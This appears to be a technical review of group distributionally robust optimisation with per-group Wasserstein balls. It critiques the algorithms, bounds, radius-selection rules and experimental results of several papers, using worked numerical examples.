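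2. **Reweight the groups.** Multiply β_g by exp(η_β ℓ(z′, y)), then divide all the weights by their sum.
3. **Update the model.** Take a gradient step on θ that lowers β_g ℓ(z′, y).

The second update is exponentiated gradient ascent, which Sagawa and colleagues also used for Group DRO. Suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25, the step size η_β is 0.1 and the chosen group has a loss of 0.9. The chosen group's weight rises to 0.267 and the other three weights each fall to 0.244. If one group's loss stays above the rest, its weight approaches one.

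The pseudocode doesn't specify whether the third update treats z′ as a constant. If it does, the gradient reaches only the last layer, and the other layers aren't trained. Training the whole network requires holding the shift z′ − z(x) constant and letting the gradient pass through z(x).

The first update takes little computation because the method works with features. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that finding the worst perturbation of the inputs is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, v) for an incoming value v. Jo and colleagues use a ResNet-50, which has such units, but they perturb features that pass through only a linear layer afterwards.

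With two classes, as in all their datasets, the worst perturbation even has a formula. Let m be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other, and let d be the difference between the two classes' last-layer weight vectors. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). A shift of Euclidean length ε_g can lower m by at most ε_g‖d‖, so the largest loss is

log(1 + exp(−m + ε_g‖d‖))

The gradient step points in exactly the worst direction, but its length is η_z(1 − p)‖d‖, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. When the model is confident and right, the step can end well short of ε_g, so η_z rather than the radius limits the movement. Jo and colleagues list the values of ε they tried but give none for η_z. Using the formula directly would remove the dependence on η_z.

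### Why the objective is an upper bound

The algorithm aims to minimise

max_β Σ_g β_g E_{P_g}[ sup { ℓ(z′, y) : ‖z′ − z(x)‖ ≤ ε_g } ]

Jo and colleagues prove that this is never smaller than the worst-case loss over the nested set. The proof starts from two results described earlier. The worst case splits into one robust group loss per group, and with order infinity the adversary can treat each example separately. Distance is measured between features, so the adversary may replace x with any image whose features lie within ε_g of z(x). The algorithm allows every vector z′ within ε_g of z(x), including vectors that no image produces, and enlarging the set of choices cannot lower the supremum.

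Only this enlargement can create a gap. The features of a ResNet-50 are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. If a feature is zero for some image and lowering it would raise the loss, the algorithm can set it to a value such as −0.3. No image can produce that value, so the bound then includes a loss that no data could cause.

Jo and colleagues expect the gap to be negligible. They argue that deep features behave like a "thickened" surface with positive volume in feature space, though they acknowledge that this is hard to prove. For the gap to be negligible, the surface would also have to be at least about ε_g thick in the directions that raise the loss. A loose bound still gives a valid guarantee, but the gap may be larger for some groups than for others. The second update would then give those groups too much weight.

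### The perturbation as a gradient penalty

For a small radius, the loss is nearly linear in the features, and Jo and colleagues use this to interpret the perturbation:

sup { ℓ(z′, y) : ‖z′ − z(x)‖ ≤ ε_g } ≈ ℓ(z(x), y) + ε_g ‖∇_z ℓ(z(x), y)‖_*

The second term penalises models whose loss changes quickly with the features. It corresponds to the norm penalty for linear models, but its strength varies between examples. With two classes, the gradient's length is (1 − p)‖d‖, so the penalty is largest where the model is wrong or unsure.

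Because the loss is convex in the last-layer features, the approximation never exceeds the exact value. When m = 2 and ε_g‖d‖ = 1, the loss is 0.127 without a perturbation, 0.246 under the approximation and 0.313 in the exact worst case. At m = 5, the same shift raises the loss only from 0.007 to 0.018. A network can therefore still bring the whole objective close to zero by fitting every training example with a wide margin, and this is the situation where Group DRO needed regularisation.

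If the gradient step ends before it reaches the radius, the loss rises, to first order, by η_z times the squared length of the gradient. This amount doesn't depend on ε_g or the size of the group, so small groups get no extra caution on those examples.

### Convergence when the features are frozen

Jo and colleagues prove that the average of the model parameters over T rounds has an expected error of at most

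2m √( 10(B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T )

In this formula, m is the number of groups, and B_Θ, B_∇ and B_ℓ are bounds on the size of the parameters, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and the loss itself. The error is the gap between the model's worst-group objective and the lowest possible one. It shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. With four groups, and with the product B_Θ B_∇ and B_ℓ each equal to one, an error of 0.1 requires about 153,000 rounds of one example each.

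The theorem assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters and that the features don't change during training. Both conditions hold if one trains only a linear last layer with cross-entropy loss and freezes the rest of the network. They fail when one trains the whole network, as Jo and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also assumes that z′ is the exact worst point, while the algorithm takes one gradient step towards it.

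### Can the network escape by enlarging its features?

The effect of a fixed radius depends on the scale of the features, so training may weaken the perturbation by enlarging them. Jo and colleagues' paper does not raise this objection. If the network multiplies its features by s and divides the last layer's weights by s, every prediction stays the same, but the perturbation lowers the margin by only ε_g‖d‖/s. The robust loss therefore approaches the ordinary loss as s grows. This works for any set of parameters, so the lowest value that the nested objective can approach is the same as for Group DRO. A ResNet-50 can rescale its features almost exactly by changing the batch-normalisation parameters in its last stage.

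A network can reduce the robust penalty by scaling up its features and scaling down its last-layer weights, to an extent that depends on what else restrains the parameters. Suppose an example has a single feature with value 2s and the last-layer weight is 1/s, so the margin is 2 for every s. With a radius of 1, the robust loss is log(1 + exp(−2 + 1/s)). It falls from 0.313 at s = 1 to 0.201 at s = 2 and 0.139 at s = 10, while the ordinary loss stays at 0.127.

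Now add an ℓ2 penalty λ(s² + 1/s²). Without the perturbation, the best scale would be s = 1. With it, the best scale depends on λ:

| λ | Best scale s | Margin lost to the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 8.7 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.97 |

A strong ℓ2 penalty thus keeps the radius meaningful, while a weak one lets the model avoid nearly nine tenths of the perturbation. Jo and colleagues tried these same three penalty strengths on Waterbirds, so a given ε may have had quite different effects across their runs.

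The example shows where training would end if it ran to the optimum. Real training starts from pretrained features and takes a limited number of small steps, so the scale may barely change. Jo and colleagues also found that raising ε above zero, with the learning rate and ℓ2 penalty held fixed, improved worst-group accuracy on the shifted versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, which suggests that the perturbation still had an effect.

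One could test the objection directly by comparing the average length of the feature vectors before and after training, with and without the perturbation. Normalising every feature vector to the same length would prevent the network from offsetting the perturbation by changing their length, but Jo and colleagues do not mention doing so.

### A fixed price in place of a radius

Konti and colleagues perturb the inputs, whose scale the network cannot change. Their algorithm goes through the whole training set in every round:

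1. **Perturb the data.** Starting from each example zᵢ, take a series of gradient steps that raise the penalised loss ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, zᵢ), where c is the transport cost and γ is a fixed price.
2. **Reweight the groups.** Average the penalised losses in each group, multiply the group's weight by the exponential of η_q times this average, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. **Update the model.** Take a gradient step on θ against the weighted average of the groups' penalised losses.

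As written, the first update changes the label along with the inputs, which makes no sense for a binary label. Sinha and colleagues hold labels fixed by assigning an infinite transport cost to any change in them. Konti and colleagues do not specify which transport cost they use in their experiments.

The weights start at the training proportions, so a small group can take a long time to gain influence. In the income data that Konti and colleagues use, the largest group has 30,301 people and the smallest has 501. If the training sample had these proportions, and the smallest group's loss were always 0.5 higher than the largest group's, then at their step size of 0.1 the two weights would become equal after 82 of the 200 rounds they ran.

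The exact dual formula for the robust group loss adds λε_g to the group's average penalised loss and picks the multiplier λ that minimises the sum. Konti and colleagues instead set λ to the same penalty weight γ for every group and drop the term γε_g, so the radius ε_g no longer appears in the algorithm. Examples in each group move until going further would add more to the penalty than to the loss. If the penalty is γ times the squared distance and the loss has constant slope G, an example moves G/(2γ). At γ = 2, a slope of 1 gives a movement of 0.25 and a slope of 0.2 gives 0.05. A single γ therefore produces different effective radii in different groups, and these radii change as the model learns. They do not depend on sample size, so a small group does not automatically get a larger ball.

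Dropping γε_g also changes the comparison between groups. If all radii are equal, the missing term is the same for every group and doesn't affect which group is worst. If the radii differ, it can change which model is best. In the earlier example, groups A and B have radii of 0.1 and 0.5, the loss is |x − θ|, and the penalty for moving a point is γ times the distance moved. For γ below 1, the penalised loss is infinite. For γ of 1 or more, moving a point never increases the penalised loss, so each group's penalised loss equals its ordinary loss and the best model is θ = 0.5, as in Group DRO. No fixed γ therefore gives the correct θ = 0.7 without the missing term, but adding γε_g back at γ = 1 does.

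Sinha and colleagues show that the radius implied by a given penalty weight γ is the average transport cost between the examples and their perturbed versions. If the perturbed points are exact maximisers, the group's worst-case loss over a ball of that radius equals its penalised loss plus γ times the radius. Konti and colleagues could therefore report an effective radius for each group.

The same identity suggests a fourth update, which neither paper uses. Each group would have its own penalty coefficient γ_g, which increases when the group's effective radius exceeds ε_g and decreases when the radius is below ε_g. Keeping γ_gε_g in the comparison would then recover the original nested problem, as long as the inner search finds the exact maximum.

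### Two claims about the penalty

Konti and colleagues define their penalised group loss as a supremum over the distributions inside the ball of radius ε_g:

sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] − γW₁(Q, P̂_g) : W₁(Q, P̂_g) ≤ ε_g }

Here P̂_g is the group's sample and W₁ is the least average transport cost under c. They then cite a proposition by Sinha and colleagues to equate this with maximising the penalised loss for each example separately and averaging the results. But in that proposition, the supremum of the penalised loss is over all distributions, not just those within a ball.

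Suppose there is a single data point at z = 1, the loss is z², the cost is (z − 1)², γ = 2 and the limit on the cost is 0.25. Without the ball, the adversary does best by moving the point to z = 2, where the penalised loss is 4 − 2 = 2. Inside the ball, it can move the point only to 1.5, where the penalised loss is 2.25 − 0.5 = 1.75. The equality holds only if the unrestricted maximum can be reached inside the ball. The mistake does not affect the algorithm, which never uses ε_g, but it hides that the radius has no effect.

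Konti and colleagues correctly say that very large values of γ make their method approximate Group DRO, because the penalty for moving data becomes too high. They also say that very small values bring it closer to DRO with a single ball, but this does not hold in general. For the same γ, the penalised version of single-ball DRO averages the groups' penalised losses using the training proportions, while their method takes the largest of them. The two agree only if all these losses are equal. That can happen at γ = 0, if every example can move to the same worst point without penalty, but the problem then covers all possible data instead of a ball. Their experiments also contradict the claim, since single-ball DRO's worst-group accuracy was near zero over the whole range of γ, while their method's stayed above 58 per cent.

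### A convergence bound and a run outside it

When two groups tie for the highest loss, the objective has a kink and no gradient. Konti and colleagues therefore measure progress on a smoothed version called the Moreau envelope. They call a model ε-stationary if the gradient of the smoothed objective has length at most ε, which now denotes accuracy. Such a model is close to one where the original objective is nearly flat, though that nearby model may not be a minimum.

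They prove that the algorithm reaches an ε-stationary point within order 1/ε⁶ rounds, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64. For a single penalised ball with exact inner maximisation, the result of Sinha and colleagues implies a bound of order 1/ε⁴. An inexact inner search adds an error that more rounds cannot remove.

The theorem requires small steps. With every constant equal to one and ε = 0.1, the model's step size would have to be about 0.00000002, while the experiments used 0.1. The proof also needs every group weight to stay above a fixed positive number, but exponentiated updates can make the weights arbitrarily small, even though they keep them positive.

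A more basic condition concerns γ. Let L_zz be the curvature constant of the loss, which limits how fast its gradient changes as the data move. The theorem relies on a lemma, taken from Sinha and colleagues, which gives the penalised loss a smoothness constant of

L_θθ + L_θz L_zθ / (γ − L_zz)

where the other constants limit how fast the gradients change with the parameters and the data. The lemma needs γ > L_zz, so that the price outweighs the curvature and each example has a single best destination. As γ falls towards L_zz, the constant grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

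Konti and colleagues use γ = 0.0001 in their main reported run. For logistic regression with weights w, the curvature can reach ‖w‖²/4, so the condition would require ‖w‖ to be below 0.02. Moving an input by one unit could then change the predicted probability by at most 0.005, which would make the model nearly useless. Their nonlinear network would also have to respond almost linearly to its inputs to meet the condition. Sinha and colleagues used a γ of about 0.37 on images of handwritten digits, which made the inner problem strongly concave for 98 per cent of the training data. They warn that the method becomes a heuristic when γ is small.

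With so low a price, the number and size of the inner steps control the perturbation. The run takes 100 steps of size 0.05. If the slope of the loss never exceeds G, the data can move no further than 100 × 0.05 × G = 5G. Take a loss of constant slope G and squared-distance cost, and compare where the 100 steps end with the point that maximises the penalised loss:

| γ | Distance after 100 steps | Distance to the maximum |
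|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5.00G | 5,000G |
| 0.01 | 4.76G | 50G |
| 0.1 | 3.17G | 5G |
| 1 | 0.50G | 0.50G |
| 8 | 0.06G | 0.06G |

At γ = 0.0001, the search covers a thousandth of the distance, and multiplying γ by 100 shortens the movement by only 5 per cent. So the steps do set the effective radius, at least in this simplified case. The limit of 5G holds for any loss with maximum slope G, and it is not small. Konti and colleagues standardise education, so a slope of 1 would let a person's education shift by up to five standard deviations.

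This could explain part of the paper's finding that results hardly depend on γ, since the three smallest values tested produce almost the same perturbation. It cannot explain all of it, because accuracy was also stable at γ = 8, where the data move about eighty times less. Either the slopes changed a lot between runs, or the size of the perturbation had little influence on accuracy in this dataset.

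Stopping early weakens one objection to a fixed γ. After a movement of 5G at γ = 0.0001, the penalty subtracts only 0.0025G² from the loss, so the algorithm compares the groups by nearly their full perturbed losses. But the effective radius still depends on how steep the loss is in each group, not on how uncertain the group's distribution is.

### The cost of finding the worst group

The methods above also have to solve the outer problem of Group DRO, which is to find the worst group while the model changes. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, by Bai, Yu and colleagues, describes how many samples this takes when losses are convex. The best known algorithms need on the order of m log(m)/ε² samples to get within ε of the lowest possible worst-group loss, where m is again the number of groups. No algorithm can do better than order m/ε², so the best known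 algorithms are within a logarithmic factor of optimal.

The convergence bound of Jo and colleagues corresponds to order m² log(m)/ε² samples, which is worse by a factor of m, the number of groups. Their algorithm draws groups uniformly and multiplies each gradient by the group's weight. When nearly all the weight is on one group, most draws contribute almost nothing to the model update. Drawing groups in proportion to their weights avoids this. The factor of m is only four for Waterbirds, but it would be 100 for a dataset with 100 groups.

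Earlier algorithms used either one sample per round or one from every group. Bai and colleagues allow any number r in between. Their algorithm draws one sample from a group chosen according to the current weights and uses it to update the model. It draws the other r − 1 from different groups, chosen uniformly, to help estimate which groups have high losses. For a fixed r, the error after t rounds is of order √(m log(m)/(rt)). Doubling r therefore halves the number of rounds needed to reach a given error but leaves the total number of samples unchanged.

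Fewer rounds can still save a lot of time. With linear classifiers on a synthetic dataset and on diabetes records, a method that used one sample per round took about 6 to 13 times as long to reach the same worst-group loss as a method with fewer rounds. On online comments, using features from a frozen language model, it took 8 to 11 times as long.

These results should extend to the nested problem if the features are frozen and the loss and its gradients are bounded. With frozen features, the robust loss for two classes has a simple formula and is convex in the last layer's weights. A faster outer solver would save much less computation in Konti and colleagues' method if it still ran the full inner search on every example in each round. Over 200 rounds, their inner search computes 20,000 gradients for each training example, compared with 200 for the model updates.

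## Choosing the radii and the groups

The methods above require as inputs a division of the data into groups and, for each group, a radius or a penalty weight that replaces it. These inputs determine which populations the guarantee covers. A group's sample size helps estimate how far its sample may be from its distribution, but not how much that distribution will change after training.

### Two reasons for a radius

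Konti and colleagues name both reasons why a group's sample can differ from the data at use: sampling error and real change. Write P̂_g for the sample, P_g for the group's distribution during training and P′_g for its distribution at use. For a Wasserstein distance built from a metric, the triangle inequality gives

d₂(P′_g, P̂_g) ≤ d₂(P_g, P̂_g) + d₂(P′_g, P_g)

The first term on the right is sampling error, which usually shrinks as the group grows. The second is the real change, which does not depend on sample size. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the images of a group with 100,000 patients change as much as those of a group with 100.

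Jo and colleagues set ε_g = ε/√n_g, with a single number ε to tune. They reason that a group with fewer samples calls for more caution about how its distribution might vary. The table shows this rule for Waterbirds with ε = 1, and an alternative that adds the same allowance of 0.1 for real change to every group:

| Group | Images | 1/√n_g | 1/√n_g + 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.134 | 0.234 |
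| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0.074 | 0.174 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.031 | 0.131 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.017 | 0.117 |

Under the rule, the smallest group's radius is √(3498/56) ≈ 7.9 times the largest group's, or 2.0 times with the allowance. The rule therefore keeps large groups almost fixed. This suits the modified datasets of Jo and colleagues, which change only a minority group, but it would protect least against changes in the largest group.

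The rule also fixes only the ratios between radii within one dataset. To choose ε, Jo and colleagues search over eight values from 12/255 to 96/255 and multiply each by the square root of the smallest group's size. That factor cancels for the smallest group, so its radius lies between 0.047 and 0.376. CelebA's smallest group, with 1,387 images, gets the same range as the smallest group in Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land. If ε carried over unchanged from Waterbirds to CelebA, the radius for CelebA's smallest group would be five times smaller than that of the smallest group in Waterbirds.

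### Does the theory support a square root?

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a concentration result, which limits how far a sample is likely to lie from its distribution. It applies to distributions with light tails, such as those with a bounded range. For data with k dimensions (k = 2 needs a slightly different formula) and a large enough sample, a Wasserstein-1 ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β if its radius is

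(log(c₁/β) / (c₂n))^(1/max(k, 2))

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and the tails. In one dimension, the radius shrinks as 1/√n. In ten dimensions, it shrinks as the tenth root of n, so halving it takes 1,024 times as many examples. If the smallest and largest Waterbirds groups had the same constants, this formula would give the following ratios between their radii:

| Dimensions | Ratio of radii |
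|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 2,048 | 1.002 |

The last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so this result would give the two groups nearly equal radii. Convergence can be faster than the formula implies if the features lie near a surface of much lower dimension, but the formula still does not support a ratio of 7.9 in general.

For balls of order infinity, which Jo and colleagues use, sampling error may not shrink as the sample grows. Suppose 30 per cent of a group are seabirds, and every seabird is at least 2 away from every waterfowl. A sample of 56 cannot contain exactly 30 per cent seabirds. If it contains 17, about 0.4 per cent of the probability mass has to move between seabirds and waterfowl. This adds only about 0.007 to the distance of order 1, but it makes the distance of order infinity at least 2. A sample of 3,498 has the same problem, because 30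 per cent of 3,498 is not a whole number either.

The square root does have a basis when the loss has a restricted form, because the worst-case loss can then be a valid bound even if the ball misses the true distribution. Take a loss w·z that is linear in the features z, and let μ_g and μ̂_g be the group's true and sample means. The true expected loss exceeds the sample average by

w·(μ_g − μ̂_g) ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ_g − μ̂_g‖

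With Euclidean transport cost, the ball adds ε_g‖w‖ to the sample average. This covers the error for every w if ε_g is at least the distance between the two means. The expected square of that distance is V_g/n_g, where V_g is the sum of the variances of the features, so a radius of order √(V_g/n_g) is enough, however many features there are. Standard results in statistical learning theory give the same 1/√n rate for the hinge and cross-entropy losses of linear classifiers if the weights and features are bounded.

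The rule is reasonable for sampling error when a linear classifier uses features fixed in advance and the groups vary about equally. If the groups vary unequally, it would be better to multiply each radius by √V_g, so that a group of 17 bird species gets a larger radius than a group of the same size with only one species. The argument does not apply to a network that learns its features from the same examples.

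### The earlier group adjustment

The rule closely resembles the term C/√n_g that Sagawa and colleagues added to each group's loss. If the steepest slope L of the loss is the same for every model, and the norm-penalty formula for order 1 applies, choosing C = εL gives the same objective. With the hinge loss, the two objectives differ because the slope depends on the model's weights.

Jo and colleagues tune both ε and C, trying 0, 1, 2 and 3 for C. At C = 3, the adjustment adds 0.40 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.05 to the loss for landbirds on land. The landbirds, the larger group, then count as worse off only if their loss before the adjustment is at least 0.35 higher. Small groups can therefore receive extra caution from both the adjustment and the balls, and only a comparison at the same C isolates the effect of the balls.

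### Holding out the ends of each group

To choose ε without data from the shifted population, Jo and colleagues create artificial shifts within the training data. They use t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points to a few dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Map the features of every training image to a single number with t-SNE.
2. Rank the images within each group by this number and cut the ranking into fifths.
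3. Hold out the top fifth for validation and train on the rest, then do the same with the bottom fifth.
4. Choose the ε with the highest minority-group accuracy across these splits.

In the Waterbirds dataset, the top fifth of the waterbirds contained mostly longer-beaked birds, and the bottom fifth contained more shorter-beaked ones. This difference can plausibly stand in for a change of species. The procedure requires group labels and a network to supply the features, but no examples of the future shift.

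The choice of ε is noisy for small groups. A fifth of 56 images is 11, so the two splits together provide only 22 minority images for testing. At 90 per cent accuracy, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, which could easily hide the differences between eight values of ε. In CelebA, a fifth of the smallest group is 277 images, so the comparison is much more reliable.

The procedure also tests only the overall scale of the radii. Raising ε enlarges every group's ball in the same proportion, so the splits can't be used to check whether the ratio of 7.9 is right. And t-SNE can only arrange variation that the training images already contain. In the modified CelebA dataset, blond men wear glasses only at test time, so no ordering of the blond men in the training set can hold out one with glasses.

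Konti and colleagues choose their penalty γ by a sweep instead. They concede that γ lacks the geometric meaning of a radius, but argue that it needs little tuning. In their comparison across several test populations, they show each method at its best-performing γ. If they judged "best" by accuracy on those populations, they used information a modeller would not have before deployment.

### Searching for each radius separately

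Jung and colleagues drop the fixed ratio between groups because policy changes or environmental variation may affect some groups more than others, and the most affected group need not be the smallest. Their method, Per-GDRO, described in a 2025 workshop abstract, has two levels. At the lower level, an algorithm trains the model against given limits on the group weights and on each group's distribution, and at the upper level, a search adjusts those limits.

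With four groups, there are five radii to choose, ρ and one ε_g per group. Trying every combination of eight values for each would take 8⁵ = 32,768 training runs, compared with eight runs for a single ε. Jung and colleagues use derivative-free surrogate optimisation, which fits a quick-to-compute approximation to the results of earlier runs and uses it to pick the next setting. The abstract reports no numerical results, so it is not evidence that separate radii improve accuracy.

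A search over the radii needs a criterion other than the robust training loss. Enlarging an ambiguity set can never lower the worst-case loss, so minimising that loss over the radii would set them all to zero. Accuracy on held-out data avoids this problem, but ordinary held-out data come from the same period as the training data. They can show that a larger radius reduces overfitting, but not which group a future policy will affect. Separate radii also make it easier for the search to fit noise in the validation results of small groups.

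### Learning the shape of the ball

A radius limits movement equally in all directions if the transport cost is Euclidean distance. In *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues learn a transport cost that varies with direction. In their main example, the cost of moving a point from z to z′ depends on ‖Lᵀ(z − z′)‖, where L is a learned matrix. Raising the cost in directions that increase the loss makes the worst case less severe.

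Without a further condition, the learned distances could grow until the adversary can hardly move anything. Ohnemus and colleagues prevent this with the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from the original sample with replacement. They set the radius so that a share 1 − β of these resamples lies within it under the starting distances. They then adjust L by gradient steps to lower the worst-case loss, with a penalty if too many resamples end up outside the ball. With 20 resamples and β = 0.1, for example, two may lie outside.

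They tested the method on portfolios of three assets, using 50 different true distributions and ten datasets drawn from each. On average, it reduced both the worst-case loss and the loss on the true distribution, with larger gains for smaller samples. The learned sets reliably contained the true distribution, but without the bootstrap condition they could shrink until they excluded it. All the true distributions were Gaussian, so the bootstrap only had to capture uncertainty in means and covariances.

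Ohnemus and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap condition has no theoretical guarantee of coverage. An idealised case shows how coverage can fail with images. Suppose any two images in a group of 56 are a distance of 1 apart. A resample leaves out about 36 per cent of the images on average and puts their weight on the others, so its Wasserstein-1 distance from the original sample averages about 0.36. But a new image from the group would also be a distance of 1 from every training image, so the true distribution is a distance of 1 from the sample. A ball whose radius is based on resamples would be far too small to contain it.

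This method could set each group's ball separately, using only that group's sample and the loss. But it addresses only sampling error, since resampling a group can't produce kinds of examples missing from the sample, such as a gull when the sample contains only ducks. The learned shape may weaken protection against real change, because it heavily penalizes movement in the directions that raise the loss most. If a new scanner shifts the images in one of those directions, an ordinary ball of similar size could cover the change while the learned one does not.

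Estimating real change requires data from more than one period or place. A hospital with five years of records could measure how far each group's data shifted from one year to the next and compare this with the distance between random halves of the group's data from a single year. The difference would suggest how much change to allow for in each group. But if the hospital used the same scanner throughout, it could not estimate from these records how much a new scanner would change the images.

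### Groups that are too coarse or too fine

A poor division into groups affects both levels of the ambiguity set. Suppose the background labels in Waterbirds are missing, so the only groups are waterbirds and landbirds. The waterbird group has 1,113 images, 5 per cent of them with land backgrounds. If a model has a loss of 2.0 on those images and 0.1 on the rest, the group's average loss is about 0.20. The adversary cannot put all the weight on those images alone, so Group DRO provides little incentive to improve the model on them.

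The inner ball could make up for this, but it would have to be large. Suppose the distance between a waterbird image on water and one on land is D. Raising the share on land from 5 to 50 per cent then requires a radius of 0.45D for order 1 and D for order infinity. The 1/√n_g rule instead shrinks the radius when the groups are merged. With ε = 1, waterbirds on land have a radius of 0.134 as a separate group, but the merged group has a radius of only 0.030.

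The partition in Konti and colleagues' income experiment is coarse in this sense. The six groups combine race and income, while the proportions of education levels change between training and test. Adding education to the group definition would turn this within-group shift in education into a change in group weights. But the smallest group has only 501 people, and splitting it by the dataset's 16 education levels would leave an average of 31 per level.

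With free weights and no inner balls, splitting a group can enlarge the ambiguity set but never shrink it, because the old group is still a mixture of its parts. But each part has less data than the whole group did. If each of the 17 kinds of waterbird on land became its own group, the rule would make their radii about four times as large, and a single unusual image could determine which group counts as the worst.

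### Examples in the wrong group

Even a low rate of wrong group labels can badly distort a small group. Suppose 5 per cent of waterbird images, chosen at random, have the wrong background label. About 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water enter the group "waterbirds on land", and about 3 of that group's 56 images leave. The group now has about 106 images, half of which show water. With the losses from the previous example, its average loss falls from 2.0 to about 1.05. The rule also reduces its radius by more than a quarter, because the group looks larger than it is.

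Errors in the class labels also put images in the wrong groups. Waterbirds labels three landbird species as waterbirds, so their images are in the waterbird groups and training penalises the model for classifying them correctly. When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points, though some of that gain may come from the corrected test labels.

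A larger radius is a poor remedy for errors in the group labels. If correcting the labels would move half of a group's probability mass a distance D, a Wasserstein ball of order 1 may need a radius of D/2 to reach the group's true distribution. A ball that large would also contain many distributions unrelated to the labelling error.

### Probabilistic group membership

Some images, such as a picture of a bird against both land and water, have no single correct group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) lets an example belong partly to several groups. Its method, PG-DRO, first uses a small set of images with known groups to train a classifier that predicts the background. If the classifier gives a waterbird image a probability of 0.6 for land and 0.4 for water, the image counts as 0.6 of an example in the waterbird-on-land group and 0.4 in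 the waterbird-on-water group. PG-DRO treats the class label as certain, so the image has zero weight in both landbird groups.

Let q_ig be the weight of example i in group g, and let ñ_g = Σᵢ q_ig be the group's effective size. PG-DRO minimises

max_g { (1/ñ_g) Σᵢ q_ig ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + C/√ñ_g }

If every weight is 0 or 1, this is Group DRO with the adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues. On CelebA, Ghosal and Li used group labels for only 988 images, while Group DRO used them for 182,637. Ghosal and Li reached slightly higher worst-group accuracy, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

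Soft weights help when the classifier is unsure about ambiguous images, but they can do harm when it is slightly unsure about every image. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct background of every waterbird image. The 1,057 waterbirds on water then contribute a total weight of 53 to the group on land, as much as the 56 real members do. The group's average loss is again about 1.05, as with 5 per cent random errors. Assigning each image to its most probable background would put all of them in the right group. Before using soft weights, it is worth checking how much of a small group's effective size comes from images that probably belong to another group.

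PG-DRO has no inner balls, but adding them is straightforward. The weights q_ig/ñ_g define a distribution over the training examples, which can serve as the centre of group g's ball. For order infinity, the robust group loss is then

(1/ñ_g) Σᵢ q_ig sup { ℓ(θ; z′) : c(z′, zᵢ) ≤ ε_g }

where zᵢ stands for the example (xᵢ, yᵢ). An ambiguous image can move a different distance in each of its groups, because each group has its own radius. Replacing n_g with ñ_g in the square-root rule would carry over the problem of doubtful labels: in the example with 0.95 certainty, the waterbirds on land would get a smaller ball because images from another group had inflated their effective size.

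## What the experiments measured

In the two studies that trained neural networks against the nested set, the nested method beat Group DRO on worst-group accuracy in every comparison. The gains ranged from 0.2 to about 20 percentage points, with the largest in the tests that are hardest to interpret.

### Three altered image datasets

The standard benchmarks change the proportions of the groups between training and test but leave the groups themselves much the same. Jo and colleagues therefore altered three image datasets. In each, they changed one minority group between training and test:

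- **CMNIST:** the test images of one group are rotated digits, while the training images are upright.
- **Waterbirds:** the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds at test time.
- **CelebA:** the blond men have no glasses in training and all wear glasses at test time.

CMNIST (Coloured MNIST) consists of handwritten digits in red or green. Digits 0 to 4 have label 0 and digits 5 to 9 have label 1. In training, 80 per cent of the images with label 0 are red and 80 per cent of those with label 1 are green, so colour is the spurious attribute. Jo and colleagues altered one group, the red images with label 1, by rotating the images 90 degrees. A quarter of all labels are deliberately wrong, so on the unaltered data a model that recognises every digit and ignores colour scores about 75 per cent in each group, and no model can expect a higher worst-group accuracy.

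The table gives results in per cent, with the spread over three runs that differ only in random seed. The average weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, Group DRO | Worst group, nested | Average, Group DRO | Average, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST, original | 73.1 ± 0.3 | 73.6 ± 0.3 | 74.8 ± 0.2 | 75.1 ± 0.5 |
| CMNIST, altered | 65.9 ± 8.2 | 71.8 ± 2.8 | 74.0 ± 0.7 | 75.0 ± 0.4 |
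| Waterbirds, original | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 92.7 ± 0.1 | 92.6 ± 0.2 |
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 94.7 ± 0.0 | 96.3 ± 0.0 |
| Waterbirds, altered | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 93.7 ± 0.2 | 94.9 ± 0.1 | 94.6 ± 0.1 |
| CelebA, original | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 90.4 ± 0.3 | 92.6 ± 0.3 | 92.7 ± 0.0 |
| CelebA, altered | 59.8 ± 3.2 | 72.1 ± 2.0 | 92.4 ± 0.3 | 91.3 ± 0.1 |

The change of species in altered Waterbirds lowers Group DRO's score by 2.4 points and the nested method's by 1.4, compared with the original images under corrected labels. Both methods appear to do better on the altered version than on the original with its uncorrected labels, because the altered version also corrects the labels of the mislabelled landbirds.

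The nested method was already slightly ahead before any group changed, so its lead on the altered data overstates how much it protects against within-group shifts. The increase in the lead is a better measure. The lead grows from 0.5 to 5.9 points on CMNIST, from 1.0 to 2.0 on Waterbirds, and from 1.1 to 12.3 on CelebA. The nested method still loses 18.3 points on CelebA when the blond men wear glasses, compared with 29.5 for Group DRO.

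The CMNIST gain of 5.9 points is too small to distinguish from noise, since its standard error is about 5.0 if the spreads are standard deviations. The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are several times their standard errors, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

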